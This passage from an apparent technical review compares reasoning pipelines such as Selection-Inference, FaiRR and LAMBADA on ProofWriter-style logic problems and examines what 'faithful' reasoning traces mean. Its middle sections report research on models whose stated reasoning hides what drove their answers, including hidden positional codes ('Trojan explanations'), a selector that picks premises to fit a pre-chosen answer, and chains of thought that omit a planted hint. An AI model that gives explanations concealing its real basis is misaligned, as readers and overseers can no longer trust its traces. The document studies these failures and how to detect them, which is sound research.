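ProofWriter's accuracy fell about 10 points overall but 27 at depth 3. The overall drop is smaller because ProofWriter lost almost nothing on statements without a proof or at depth 0, which a system can get right without deriving anything. FaiRR lost about 7 points at depth 3.

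Sanyal and colleagues conclude that ProofWriter had learned accidental patterns involving the names. FaiRR had less opportunity to do so because its composer receives only the chosen rule and facts. This explanation fits the results for names, but FaiRR's modular design did not protect it against unfamiliar words in general. When the team instead replaced adjectives, such as "blue" with "soft", ProofWriter scored 97.8% and FaiRR 96.7%. When they changed both names and adjectives, ProofWriter scored 94.8% and FaiRR 95.4%.

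Both models had far more trouble with looser phrasing. ParaRules is a set of ProofWriter-style problems that paid workers rewrote in freer English, for example changing "Bob is cold" to "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". The iterative ProofWriter model, trained only on template sentences, got 62.13% of these answers right, and FaiRR did about as badly. After training on ParaRules examples as well, FaiRR reached 98.7%. Accuracy on generated rules thus transfers poorly to ordinary wording unless the training data include some.

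FaiRR is slightly less accurate than the iterative model on the usual problems, but it is faster. It took an average of 0.28 hours on sets of development questions, compared with 1.01 hours for the iterative model, because it derives mainly the conclusions needed to answer the question. When Sanyal and colleagues limited how many conclusions a system could derive, FaiRR did better under tight limits, but the iterative model matched it, and sometimes beat it, when the limit reached ten.

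### Why smaller models score higher

FaiRR and ProofWriter score about 99% and the Faithful Reasoning system scores 88.1%, but these figures come from different mixtures of questions. The Faithful Reasoning system uses models with 7 billion parameters, while FaiRR's composer and the smaller ProofWriter models are versions of T5 with 770 million.

Accuracy on ProofWriter depends heavily on the mix of questions. The test set for its depth-5 part has 8,000 unprovable questions and about 2,000 at each depth from 0 to 5, so half of the questions can be answered correctly without deduction. Creswell and Shanahan left out the unprovable and depth-0 questions, and depth-5 questions make up about a quarter of their average. FaiRR's 99.2% includes unprovable and depth-0 questions, and none deeper than three steps.

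To make the comparison fairer, the next table gives only the systems' scores at depths 1, 2, 3 and 5, with an unweighted average of the four. "Unknown" is a wrong answer to every question here. The ProofWriter figures are for the 770-million-parameter models.

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Reasoning system | 99.4 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 88.2 |
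| FaiRR | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.4 | 79.2 | 92.7 |
| ProofWriter, iterative | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| ProofWriter, one pass | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.6 |

The gap between FaiRR and the Faithful Reasoning system shrinks from 11 points to 4.5, and nearly all of the remaining gap comes from depth 5. The ProofWriter models still lead by 10 points or more, so the choice of questions does not explain their advantage.

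Differences in training data don't obviously explain it either. Creswell and Shanahan trained on problems of up to five steps, while the other three systems in the table trained on problems of up to three steps and still did better at depth 5. The contexts may differ too. Creswell and Shanahan seem to have taken each depth from the part of ProofWriter with that maximum depth, since they include no depth 4. If so, their one-step questions came from contexts with fewer than two possible conclusions on average, compared with about nine for the other systems. That would make the shallow questions easier for their system.

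Model size is also a poor explanation. When Tafjord and colleagues trained one-pass models on problems of up to three steps, the 770-million-parameter model answered 98.9% of five-step questions correctly, and the 11-billion-parameter model answered 93.7%.

FaiRR and SI have to choose useful steps, and both get worse as proofs grow longer. The iterative model probably avoids this decline because it derives everything and so never has to choose. Sanyal and colleagues found that it derived all the intermediate conclusions a proof needed at every depth, while FaiRR's share fell to about 95% on the deepest problems. Deriving everything is practical here only because the contexts are small.

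The one-pass model needs a different explanation because it has no loop. It writes its answer before its proof and got 98.9% of the five-step answers right, but only 24.4% of its proofs at that depth exactly matched a gold proof. The similar Proof + Answer baseline, which writes the proof first, got only 60.4% of the answers right, even though it was trained on longer problems. The order of answer and proof, the model family and the training examples may all matter, and no experiment separates their effects. Still, the T5 result shows that a model can answer these questions almost perfectly without reproducing most of the gold proofs.

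## What faithfulness means here and how it was tested

A model that answers nearly every question correctly but rarely matches the gold proof may have found other valid proofs, or it may have reached its answers independently of the proofs it wrote. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases. The SI papers and FaiRR claim that their pipelines rule out the second because their reasoning is "faithful" or "causal". However, they don't all use these words in the same sense, and a trace can be faithful in one sense but not in another.

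### Four definitions

Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its "underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity". They build up the notion of a valid trace in four definitions:

1. A reasoning step is a pair ⟨*s*, *i*⟩. The selection *s* is a set of statements, and the inference *i* is a single statement.
2. A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨*C*, *T*⟩. The context *C* is a set of statements, and *T* is a sequence of steps ⟨*s*₀, *i*₀⟩, ⟨*s*₁, *i*₁⟩, …, ⟨*s*ₙ, *i*ₙ⟩.
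3. A trace is connected if every statement in every selection *s*ₖ is either in *C* or the same as an earlier inference *i*ⱼ, with *j* < *k*.
4. A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its own selection.

In a valid trace, every conclusion follows from the original context, so everything in the trace is true if the context is true. The first selection can contain only statements from *C*, so *i*₀ follows from *C*. The second can contain only statements from *C* and *i*₀, so *i*₁ also follows from *C*, and the same is true of every later step.

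The lion problem shows how a trace can fail. Its facts are that the cow visits the lion (1), the lion visits the cow (2) and the cow is rough (3). Its rules are that rough things visit the lion (0), that the lion is nice if something visits the cow and the cow visits the lion (4), and that nice things visit the lion (5). The three traces below all reach the correct conclusion, that the lion visits the lion.

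| Trace | First step | Second step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | 4, 2, 1 → The lion is nice | 5, "The lion is nice" → The lion visits the lion | valid |
| Wrong fact | 4, 3, 1 → The lion is nice | 5, "The lion is nice" → The lion visits the lion | connected but invalid |
| Missing step | 5, "The lion is nice" → The lion visits the lion | none | not connected |

The second trace applies rule 4 to the fact that the cow is rough, but the rule requires something that visits the cow. Every statement the trace selects is available, and its conclusions match those of the full proof word for word, but the first conclusion doesn't follow from the statements selected for it. The third trace makes a single valid inference, but its premise "The lion is nice", though true, is neither in the context nor an earlier conclusion.

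None of the four definitions refers to the question, so the useless step of inferring from sentences 0 and 3 that the cow visits the lion is a valid trace on its own, whatever the question is. The definitions also don't cover how the halter gets from the last conclusion to the answer. A system could therefore produce only valid traces and still answer badly.

### What the design guarantees and what it assumes

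If the selection module produces well-formed output, the pipeline guarantees that traces are connected, because every sentence number refers to either a sentence in the context or an earlier conclusion.

The design cannot guarantee the other part of validity, that each inference is logically correct. Creswell and Shanahan state that their system produces valid traces assuming the inference module is logically correct, and they acknowledge that a language model may not be. In their comparison table, the column for the fourth definition records only whether a system has an "incentive" to make correct inferences. SI has one because its inference module never receives the question.

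The inference module's near-perfect scores on ProofWriter support the assumption, but only for selections taken from gold proofs. The guarantee holds only if the module is correct on every selection it receives. In principle it could be, even in the wrong-fact trace, where a module could correctly conclude from sentences 4, 3 and 1 that the cow is rough, since this repeats a premise. But a module trained only on gold steps has learned to write the second half of the rule instead, as it did in the trace about Erin.

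The search does not remove this problem, since three of the ten ProofWriter traces that the value function scored highest were connected but invalid.

Connectedness still makes a trace easier to check, because the reader only has to compare each conclusion with the two or three sentences beside it. Without it, the reader must also search for every premise in the context, which may have 25 sentences.

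### Causal, faithful and plausible

The May paper, *Selection-Inference*, instead calls a trace "causal", meaning that "each step follows from, and depends on, the previous step". It contrasts this with post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model produces its explanation after the answer or alongside it, so the answer cannot depend on the explanation. Chain-of-thought prompting falls in between, because the steps come before the answer but nothing forces the model to use them.

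This description combines dependence on the selection with logical validity. The design enforces dependence, because the inference module works only from the selection, but it doesn't ensure that the conclusion logically "follows from" the selection. The wrong-fact trace would be causal in the sense of dependence, since the module would have written its conclusion from sentences 4, 3 and 1 alone.

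Sanyal and colleagues also mean dependence when they call FaiRR faithful. Its modules choose the rule and facts before the composer writes the conclusion, which ensures a causal relation from the proof to the conclusion. They cite as further evidence of faithfulness that FaiRR's errors are easier to interpret than ProofWriter's, because a reader can tell which module went wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use a broader definition, which Sanyal and colleagues cite. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a separate model that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions may produce very convincing text, but nothing ties that text to how the other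 model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such explanations dangerous where decisions have serious consequences, as when a judge reads the explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

By this standard, the wrong-fact trace could be entirely faithful. If the pipeline passed sentences 4, 3 and 1 to the inference module and used the result, the trace accurately records bad reasoning. A model that had memorised the answer could print the full proof beside it, and that proof would be valid but would misrepresent where the answer came from.

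Jacovi and Goldberg also set rules for testing faithfulness, and some of the evidence for these pipelines doesn't meet them. They exclude human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people can only judge whether an explanation is plausible. This counts against using FaiRR's readable errors as evidence. They also exclude human-provided gold labels, because these reflect what a model should have done, and a model's explanation can be faithful even when its answer is wrong. ProofWriter's gold proofs come from a program, but the same reasoning applies to them. Agreement with a gold proof measures the quality of the reasoning but doesn't show whether the system used it.

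They also warn against trusting a model because its designers call it "inherently interpretable". They treat this as a claim to test, and they expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree. A pipeline might be faithful enough for one task or kind of input and not for another.

### How the question can leak into the proof

The main objection to SI's claim is that, although the inference module doesn't receive the question, the selection module does, and it chooses what the inference module receives. Suppose the selection module has in effect already picked an answer, perhaps because rule 5 ends with the same words as the question. It could then select rule 5 and any fact about the lion, and the inference module would probably complete the rule. The result would look like a deduction, even though the selection module had chosen the premises to fit the answer.

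A follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, analyses this problem in a simpler system, where a selector highlights some words in a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input, which is also the argument for SI's inference module.

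Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways such a system can mislead. The first, which they call a Trojan explanation, encodes the selector's decision in the pattern of highlights. For example, the selector might highlight the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another, and the predictor could then ignore what the words mean. The second is a dominant selector, which bases its decision on one passage but highlights another to lead the predictor to the same decision. The highlighted passage may look reasonable to a reader.

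To look for hidden signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On IMDB film reviews, which are either positive or negative, this model predicted one system's decisions 69.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On news articles in four categories, it predicted two systems' decisions 41.4% and 42.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. For a third system, FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately, the model's accuracy was closer to chance, at 54.2% on the reviews and 35.4% on the news. The positions therefore carry information about the decision, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the results don't prove the predictors used it.

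A secret code of this kind is unlikely in SI, because Creswell and Shanahan trained each module separately on steps from gold proofs and never trained the whole pipeline to get answers right. Training therefore gave the inference module no chance to learn a code from the selection module and no reward for using one.

A dominant selector is harder to rule out, because the training data can lead to similar behavior. The last step of a gold proof always uses a rule whose conclusion matches or contradicts the statement in question. The selection module can therefore learn to look for such a rule, which is correct at the last step but a shortcut at any earlier one.

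One of the traces in the August supplement fits this pattern. The question is whether Gary is smart. One rule makes anyone who is red and kind smart, and the context states that Gary is kind. The gold proof takes five steps to establish that he is also red, then applies the rule. The system first inferred, correctly, that Gary is rough. It then selected the rule and "Gary is kind" twice, once for each condition, and concluded that Gary is smart, which was the right answer. The value function gave this trace one of its lowest scores, but the search still returned it. A single case can't show whether the question influenced the selection module's choice of the rule or the module simply made an error.

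The separate inference module seems to limit such shortcuts. EntailmentWriter + Answer, which is given the question throughout, was asked whether the dog does not chase the dog. In its last step, it combined the rule that nice things chase the cow with the statement that the dog chases the cow, and concluded that "the dog does not chase the dog". This is the statement it was asked about, and nothing like it appears in either premise. In SI's printed ProofWriter errors, by contrast, the conclusion is always the one that the selected rule would give if its conditions held.

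The question can also affect the answer through the halter. In the ProofWriter version, the halter receives the question together with the newest conclusion, since it has to compare the two. A diagram in the August paper presents SI as the only system whose answer doesn't depend directly on the question, which isn't true of this version. On the science questions, the question influences when the halter stops and therefore which conclusion it uses to pick an option.

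### Why leakage may not matter

The best reply is that the reason for choosing the premises doesn't matter as long as the inferences are valid. Mathematicians often become convinced of a theorem before they can prove it, and this doesn't weaken the proof. A valid trace can end only in a statement that follows from the context. Even if the selection module had started from the wrong answer, that the lion does not visit the lion, a correct inference module could not derive that answer from any selection of the six sentences.

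The question also has to enter somewhere. Without it, the pipeline would have to derive every possible consequence, like the iterative ProofWriter model.

This reply is convincing for generated rule bases, provided the inferences are valid. But the inference module is least reliable when the premises don't fit together, and a selection module biased towards a particular conclusion will tend to pick such premises, so the two weaknesses reinforce each other. The reply is also weaker where a context contains evidence on both sides, as everyday arguments often do, because someone who picks only the helpful sentences can make a reasonable case for either answer.

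Even a valid proof with well-chosen premises shows only that the answer is justified, which is enough for a user deciding whether to accept that answer. The proof is not enough to predict how the system will handle the next question, because the system may have used a shortcut that agreed with a valid proof this time but may not do so again.

### Counting made-up facts

Creswell and Shanahan tested connectedness by counting the problems on which each system used a fact not in the context. The table shows the percentage of these problems in EntailmentBankQA without distractors (Task 1) and with them (Task 2), and the highest percentage at any depth of ProofWriter.

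| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | ProofWriter, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI + halter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof Only + halter | 15 | 23 | 4 |
| Proof + Answer | 10 | 60 | 1 |

Creswell and Shanahan say the 1% for SI is probably due to selections with the wrong syntax, which a program could filter out. Their most striking comparison, 60% against almost none, comes from Task 2 alone. On Task 1, Proof + Answer made up facts on 10% of the problems.

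EntailmentWriter did almost as well as SI, although it writes its whole proof in one pass with the question in its input. Both refer to the sentences of the context by number. This numbering therefore seems to explain most of SI's advantage on this test, and one-pass systems can use it too.

On ProofWriter, even the models that write out their premises in full learned to take them only from the context. They had far more trouble doing this on science questions, perhaps because a language model has read many sentences about topics like friction and photosynthesis that would fit into a proof. Some of the made-up facts may well have been true, but they don't come from the context, so a reader who trusts the context has no reason to trust them.

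### Giving the system the wrong context

A system that reasons from its context should fail when the context is irrelevant. To test this, Creswell and Shanahan paired each Task 1 question with the context from another problem. The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the last column shows the second divided by the first.

| System | Right context | Random context | Ratio |
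|---|---|---|---|
| SI + halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 13% |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 46% |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 46% |

Creswell and Shanahan conclude that cheating or chance could account for almost half of the baselines' accuracy but for less than 12.5% of SI's. The published figures give 13.0% for SI, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

The comparison is harder to interpret than it looks because the questions are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Both baselines score within about five points of that. They may have used what they learned in training, but they may equally have guessed because they had no way to decline. SI can return "Unknown", which counts as wrong, so it can score below chance even if it relies on knowledge from training as much as the baselines do.

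Creswell and Shanahan don't report how many "Unknown" answers SI gave on this test, which makes its 9.4% score hard to interpret. If SI chose an option for only 9.4% of the questions and was always right, it must have had some source of information other than a relevant context. If it chose options at random for 38% of them, it would also have scored about 9.4%. In that case it wasn't using another source, but its halter was stopping on conclusions irrelevant to the question.

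Memory can help the halter in at least one way, because its second prompt leaves out the question but includes the answer options. Creswell and Shanahan say the options could not be used on their own to find the answer. This is true of options such as "kilometers" and "meters". But in one of their printed examples, the options are four sentences saying that a hare sheds its fur to stay clean, to move quickly, to keep its home warm or to blend into its habitat. A model could pick the last option from what it learned about hares in training, without any reasoning trace.

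### Right answers without the facts

The ProofWriter version of the test is more revealing. Creswell and Shanahan kept the rules that each proof needed and removed all the facts, so no valid proof was possible. "Unknown" was the only justified response, but they scored the systems against the original answers, True or False. The table gives the percentage correct over all depths. Its last column is for the test without facts and gives the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, leaving out "Unknown" answers. Random guessing would score zero on this measure.

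| System | All sentences | Facts removed | Correct minus wrong, facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI + halter | 78.3 | 29.5 | 28.7 |
| Proof + Answer | 65.4 | 61.2 | 22.4 |
| EntailmentWriter + Answer | 53.5 | 53.4 | 6.8 |

Creswell and Shanahan emphasise the size of each system's drop in accuracy, which was 48.8 points for SI and 4.3 and 0.1 for the baselines. They take this as evidence that only SI reliably uses its reasoning trace. They suggest that the baselines may look for a rule whose conclusion matches the question and answer accordingly, without checking whether the rule's conditions hold.

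They also mention that SI returned "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases. The rest of this paragraph is calculated from the published figures, assuming that this percentage and SI's 29.5% accuracy refer to the same questions. Out of 1,000 questions, SI answered 303, getting 295 right and 8 wrong. Its answers were therefore about 97% accurate, although the facts needed to justify them were missing.

Guessing can't explain this result, because it would have produced about 150 wrong answers instead of 8. If all 8 were unlucky guesses, there were probably about 8 lucky ones too. That leaves roughly 287 questions for which the remaining rules must have contained some clue to the right answer.

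The way the test was built suggests how the pipeline could answer correctly without the facts. One problem in the August supplement needs a single rule: if someone eats the bald eagle, then the bald eagle is not kind. The full context also includes the fact that the cat eats the bald eagle, but removing the facts leaves only the rule. Suppose the selection module picks the rule twice, once as the rule and once in place of the fact, much as it picked "Gary is kind" twice. If the inference module then writes the rule's conclusion, "The bald eagle is not kind", the halter will correctly answer True to that statement and False to the opposite statement, even though the context no longer includes the fact needed to apply the rule.

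This shortcut works because Creswell and Shanahan removed the unnecessary rules along with the facts. The remaining rules all come from a correct proof, so the last one always leads to the right answer, and a system that just asserted that rule's conclusion would almost never be wrong. In a full context, other rules might lead to the opposite conclusion, so the same shortcut would cause more errors.

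The inference module is known to behave this way. To make a faulty example for the value function, Creswell and Shanahan's program gave the module a selection with one fact, that the bald eagle is nice, and two rules. The second rule, which was in the place of a fact, was that anyone nice and not cold is not round. The module output "The bald eagle is not round". It applied the rule without a premise that the bald eagle is not cold, and an earlier step in the same trace had established that the bald eagle is cold.

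The selection module may contribute by going straight to the rule that matches the question. That would be the leakage predicted in the objection, but the test can't confirm it. In a one-step problem, there is only one rule to pick. In deeper problems, the answer would be the same whether the module skipped to the last rule or worked through the rules in order while the inference module asserted each conclusion.

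The halter cannot be the main cause, because it never receives the context and the negated twins prevent it from getting more than half of the answers right without using the conclusion. A mistake in preparing the data, such as leaving some facts in the contexts, would also explain the result, but the published examples show no sign of one.

The most likely explanation is therefore that the inference module ignores a rule's conditions, and that the rules in this set rarely lead to a wrong conclusion when it does. One could check this by sorting the 303 answers by type of rule. Some rules name the subject of their conclusion, like the one about the bald eagle. Others apply to "something" or "someone", and without any facts the inference module has no name to put in. If the explanation is right, SI should have answered far more questions that depend on the first type of rule.

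This changes how the systems compare. By the measure in the last column, SI got more unjustified right answers than either baseline, even after allowing for luck. Creswell and Shanahan are still correct that SI relied on the facts much more. With all the sentences in place, SI's answers are nearly always right, so its score on the same measure would be close to 78. It therefore lost about 50 points when the facts were removed, while Proof + Answer lost about 8, from 30.8 to 22.4.

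The 295 correct answers also show why the definition of "faithful" matters. If the explanation above is right, SI's conclusions did depend on its selections, as the May paper requires. A reader could see from the traces exactly which rules the system had used, which is roughly what Jacovi and Goldberg ask for. But no trace could be valid, so in these cases the system fails the standard Creswell and Shanahan set.

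### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A direct test of the inference module would swap one sentence in its selection, giving it sentences 4, 3 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1, and count how often it still writes "The lion is nice". A program could generate thousands of such cases from ProofWriter, and the error rate would show how often the assumption behind the guarantee of validity fails. Replacing the whole selection, for example with sentences 0 and 3, would be a weaker test, because the module would have to write something different when none of the original words were there.

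Another experiment would be to edit a conclusion and rerun the rest of the pipeline, to test whether later steps depend on earlier ones. After the first round on the lion problem, one could change "The lion is nice" to "The lion is round". One would also have to remove fact 2, because the pipeline could otherwise derive the original conclusion again and reach the same answer legitimately. Rule 5 should then not apply in the next round. If the system still concludes that the lion visits the lion, it has not used its own first step.

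In *PINTO*, Wang et al. (2023) trained a model to answer questions using a written rationale and to be less confident when they had altered the rationale. They found its rationales more faithful than those of competing methods. However, this training gives the model an advantage in any test that alters rationales, so the test would need kinds of changes that were not used in training.

The missing-facts test would be more informative if it kept all the rules and removed only one fact that every proof needs. In the lion problem, removing fact 1, that the cow visits the lion, is not enough, because the cow is rough and the fact can be derived again with rule 0. Removing fact 2 breaks every proof. A system that checks the rules' conditions should then return "Unknown", while one that asserts their conclusions without checking would still answer "True".

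Leakage through the selection module needs a separate test. Creswell and Shanahan give a pair of questions, whether the bald eagle is kind and whether it is not, for which the system wrote identical traces with identical scores, so the wording of the question didn't change the proof. But an early guess that the bald eagle is not kind would lead to the same selections for both questions, so such pairs can't reveal whether the system guessed early. An experimenter could instead add a misleading hint to the question, such as that an expert believes the answer is False, and see whether the selections change.

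In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied free-form chains of thought by planting hints in questions. They gave models each question with and without the hint and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a chain of thought can leave out something that determined the answer.

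SI would need a slightly different version of this experiment. Its selection module outputs only sentence numbers, so its trace cannot include a mention of a hint. If a hint did change the selections, the trace would still look like an ordinary proof, and we could detect the influence only by comparing the selections made with and without the hint.

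## Independent tests, recurring failures and later remedies

In December 2022, Kazemi and colleagues at Google ran SI as a baseline for their system, LAMBADA. They used PaLM 540B, a model 77 times the size of the one in the May paper. They kept the original worked examples for ProofWriter and wrote similar ones for PrOntoQA. The pipeline ran for a fixed number of rounds, with five for the deepest problems.

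LAMBADA uses backward chaining. If no fact proves or disproves a statement, it picks a rule with a matching conclusion and tries to prove each of the rule's conditions the same way. It stops when the facts prove or disprove the statement, when no rule applies, or when it reaches a depth limit.

### The re-test with PaLM

LAMBADA's accuracy was 56% higher than Selection-Inference's (SI's) in relative terms on the deepest ProofWriter problems, with unprovable statements included, and 113% higher on five-step PrOntoQA problems. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, SI got at most 64% right on the first set and 47% on the second. PrOntoQA questions have only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would have scored higher than SI did on the five-step problems.

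Chain-of-thought prompting also beat SI. LAMBADA's relative lead over chain of thought was 44% on ProofWriter and 37% on PrOntoQA, so SI reached about 92% of chain of thought's accuracy on ProofWriter and 64% on PrOntoQA. SI also needed 3.8 times as many model calls as LAMBADA at depth 1 and 11.8 times as many at depth 5.

Kazemi and colleagues examined depth-5 ProofWriter problems where a proof existed but SI answered "Unknown". A question that needs all five steps can't be proved if even one inference is a repeat, and only 29% of these runs had no repeats. In 10% there were just two different conclusions, and in 7% all five were identical.

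The test settings probably made this worse. Kazemi and colleagues set the model's sampling temperature to zero, so it always produced its most probable output. If a round only repeats a known conclusion, the next round starts from the same or almost the same input. The model is then likely to select the same premises again, and can keep doing so until the rounds run out. Sampling several selections, as Creswell and Shanahan do, lets the pipeline try other premises.

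The decline in SI's success from round to round on PrOntoQA is surprising, because a pipeline that is making progress has fewer steps left to find. However, the team measured the decline only on provable statements that SI had failed to prove.

SI also answered "disproved" too often when there were two options and "unknown" too often when there were three. These are probably the same failure, because the two-option test merged "unknown" with "disproved" in its scoring, so a missing proof counted as a disproof.

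Removing the unprovable statements from ProofWriter made chain of thought look much better, and it stayed competitive with LAMBADA even on deep problems. But when Kazemi and colleagues read 50 of chain of thought's correct depth-5 answers, only 28% had a correct proof. The main error was inventing facts or rules. The model could also have guessed answers from the word "not", because most statements containing it were false and most of the others were true.

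This shortcut also weakens Creswell and Shanahan's defence of showing the question to the halter. The negated twins balance the true and false answers, but a question's wording can still indicate its answer. If 80% of the provable statements are positive, a halter that answers "False" whenever the question contains "not", and "True" otherwise, is right 80% of the time. The halter may therefore have contributed to SI's correct answers in the test without facts, although it would first have had to stop on some conclusion.

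Kazemi and colleagues tested only the prompted form of SI. They used neither a learned halter nor value-guided search, both of which require labelled reasoning steps for training, and they left experiments with verifiers to future work. Their results are therefore evidence against the May method but don't show how the August system would have performed.

### SI on later models

In *DetermLR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran SI on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with 600 three-way questions from the deepest part of ProofWriter. SI got 50.2% right, taking 18.5 steps per question on average. Chain of thought got 45.0%, and a vote among 16 sampled chains of thought got 48.7%, so most of SI's small lead disappeared once chain of thought could also make many attempts.

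In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) used stronger models and a stricter measure. They read the outputs by hand and counted a proof as correct only if every step leading to the answer was valid. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs. PrOntoQA-OOD is a later, more varied version of PrOntoQA, and LogicTree is He and Roy's own system.

| Dataset | Model | Chain of thought | SI | LAMBADA | LogicTree |
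|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 55.3 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o | 73.5 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 97.0 |
| ProofWriter | Llama-3.3 70B | 75.5 | 61.7 | 81.7 | 95.8 |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | GPT-4o-mini | 55.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 87.5 |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | GPT-4o | 83.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 99.0 |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | Llama-3.3 70B | 88.5 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 97.0 |

SI beat chain of thought with all three models on PrOntoQA-OOD, but only with the weakest model on ProofWriter. Moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised the ProofWriter score by 22 points for chain of thought and 13 for SI. This weakens the case for SI because the scores measure proof quality, which is the main reason to use the method.

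He and Roy blame the way SI starts each round. The selection module receives the whole enlarged context, with nothing marking the latest conclusion as the place to continue from. It often picks a rule and facts that don't fit together, or that lead to a conclusion already in the context. Both faults use up the fixed number of rounds and leave the proof unfinished. In 100 ProofWriter problems they checked by hand, only a small share of GPT-4o's SI inferences produced a new fact.

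Many of the failed rounds produced no conclusion. The fine-tuned inference module of 2022 tended to output a rule's conclusion even when a condition was missing. If GPT-4o more often draws no conclusion in such cases, the error has become less harmful, because it wastes a round but adds no false statement to the context.

LogicTree deals with both faults. It starts from one fact and picks the rules that this fact could help trigger. For each rule, a module either draws the conclusion, rejects the rule, or reports that some conditions are still unmet. In the last case, another module searches the context for the missing facts. On the lion problem, fact 2 (the lion visits the cow) would lead to rule 4, and the search would then find fact 1 (the cow visits the lion). A program discards any conclusion already in the context.

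Search order also matters. When LogicTree tried facts and rules in random order on ProofWriter, it took 47.0 steps on average and got 91.7% of the proofs right. Ranking them by their overlap in subjects and predicates, which an ordinary grammar parser can measure, cut this to 23.5 steps and raised accuracy to 97.0%. Like FaiRR, though, LogicTree requires a context already sorted into facts and rules.

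### Is forward chaining to blame?

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that backward chaining suits language models better. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *From Hypothesis to Premises* with a closer comparison, which changed only the reasoning strategy in a GPT-4 system. Working backward gave 89.4% accuracy on ProofWriter, compared with 81.2% for forward chain-of-thought reasoning.

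However, LogicTree chains forward and beats LAMBADA in every row of the table above. Tree of Thoughts, which He and Roy also ran forward, beat LAMBADA on ProofWriter with GPT-4o by 91.0% to 86.7%. Kazemi and colleagues themselves found that simply writing a chain of thought backward made its proofs substantially worse. Forward chaining can evidently work well if the system tracks what it has derived and which conditions are still unmet, but prompted SI tracks neither.

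### A guide to diagnosing failures

The following table matches the common failures to the part of the pipeline that most likely caused them.

| Symptom in the trace | Module at fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion repeats one already in the context | Selection | Discard it and sample a different selection |
| A round gives no conclusion because a fact is missing | Selection | Keep the rule and search the context for the fact |
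| The steps are valid but bring the answer no closer | Selection | Use value-guided search, or work backward from the question |
| A rule's conclusion appears although a condition is unmet | Inference, after a bad selection | Check the step with a logic program before adding the conclusion |
| The steps are valid but end before the answer | Halter, or the fixed number of rounds | Allow more rounds, or pass the problem to a theorem prover |
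| The answer is "disproved" but nothing contradicts the statement | Rule for reading off the answer | Answer "Unknown" unless the negation has been derived |

The first and last remedies require little computation on generated rules, since a program only has to compare strings. An unmet condition is the most dangerous fault because it can add a false statement to the context. Most work on formal checking since 2024 addresses this fault.

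### Checking each step formally

An early approach, *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia and colleagues, 2024), constrained the model's output so that its deductions had to be sound, according to *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026). In SI's terms, this replaces the unrestricted inference module, but the model still chooses the steps.

Sheshanarayana and Magar (2025), in *ProofSketch*, moved the deduction into a conventional program. The program translates the context into facts and rules, derives every consequence and looks for the answer among them. If it finds none, a language model writes up to four short "sketches", each with a proposed answer and a few simple claims such as "Anne is kind". The program checks these claims against the derived consequences and prefers the sketch with the most support. Exhaustive forward chaining replaces SI's whole loop,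 and the model no longer writes a chain of steps.

The table gives the results on 300 ProofWriter questions. An answer counts as certified if the program has verified all its claims or found the answer directly.

| Model | Best chain-of-thought accuracy | ProofSketch accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 52% | 84% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47% | 54% | 42% |

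With Mistral-7B, 84% of the answers were certified but 48% were wrong, so at least 32% of all answers were certified but wrong. The certificate covers the claims but not the step from the claims to the answer. A sketch could correctly state that Anne is kind and then give the wrong answer about whether she is quiet.

The low accuracy is also odd, because a program that has every consequence of the context can answer by lookup, as the iterative ProofWriter method does. With a correct translation, lookup would be right nearly every time without a language model. The program probably failed to parse many sentences or to match the question to its list of consequences.

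### Training a model to write valid steps

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, used a logic solver during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Their model writes each step as a list of premises, a conclusion and the name of a logical rule. If *D* is the set of premises and *c* the conclusion, the solver tests whether

*D* ∪ {not *c*}

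is contradictory. If it is, *c* follows from *D*, and later steps may use it.

In the lion problem, sentences 4, 2 and 1 contradict "The lion is not nice", so the solver accepts the step. Sentences 4, 3 and 1 don't contradict it, because the cow can be rough and visit the lion without anything visiting the cow. The solver would reject this step, which SI's inference module is prone to accept. This design keeps SI's growing context and explicit premises, but one model now does both selection and inference, and the solver determines which conclusions are added.

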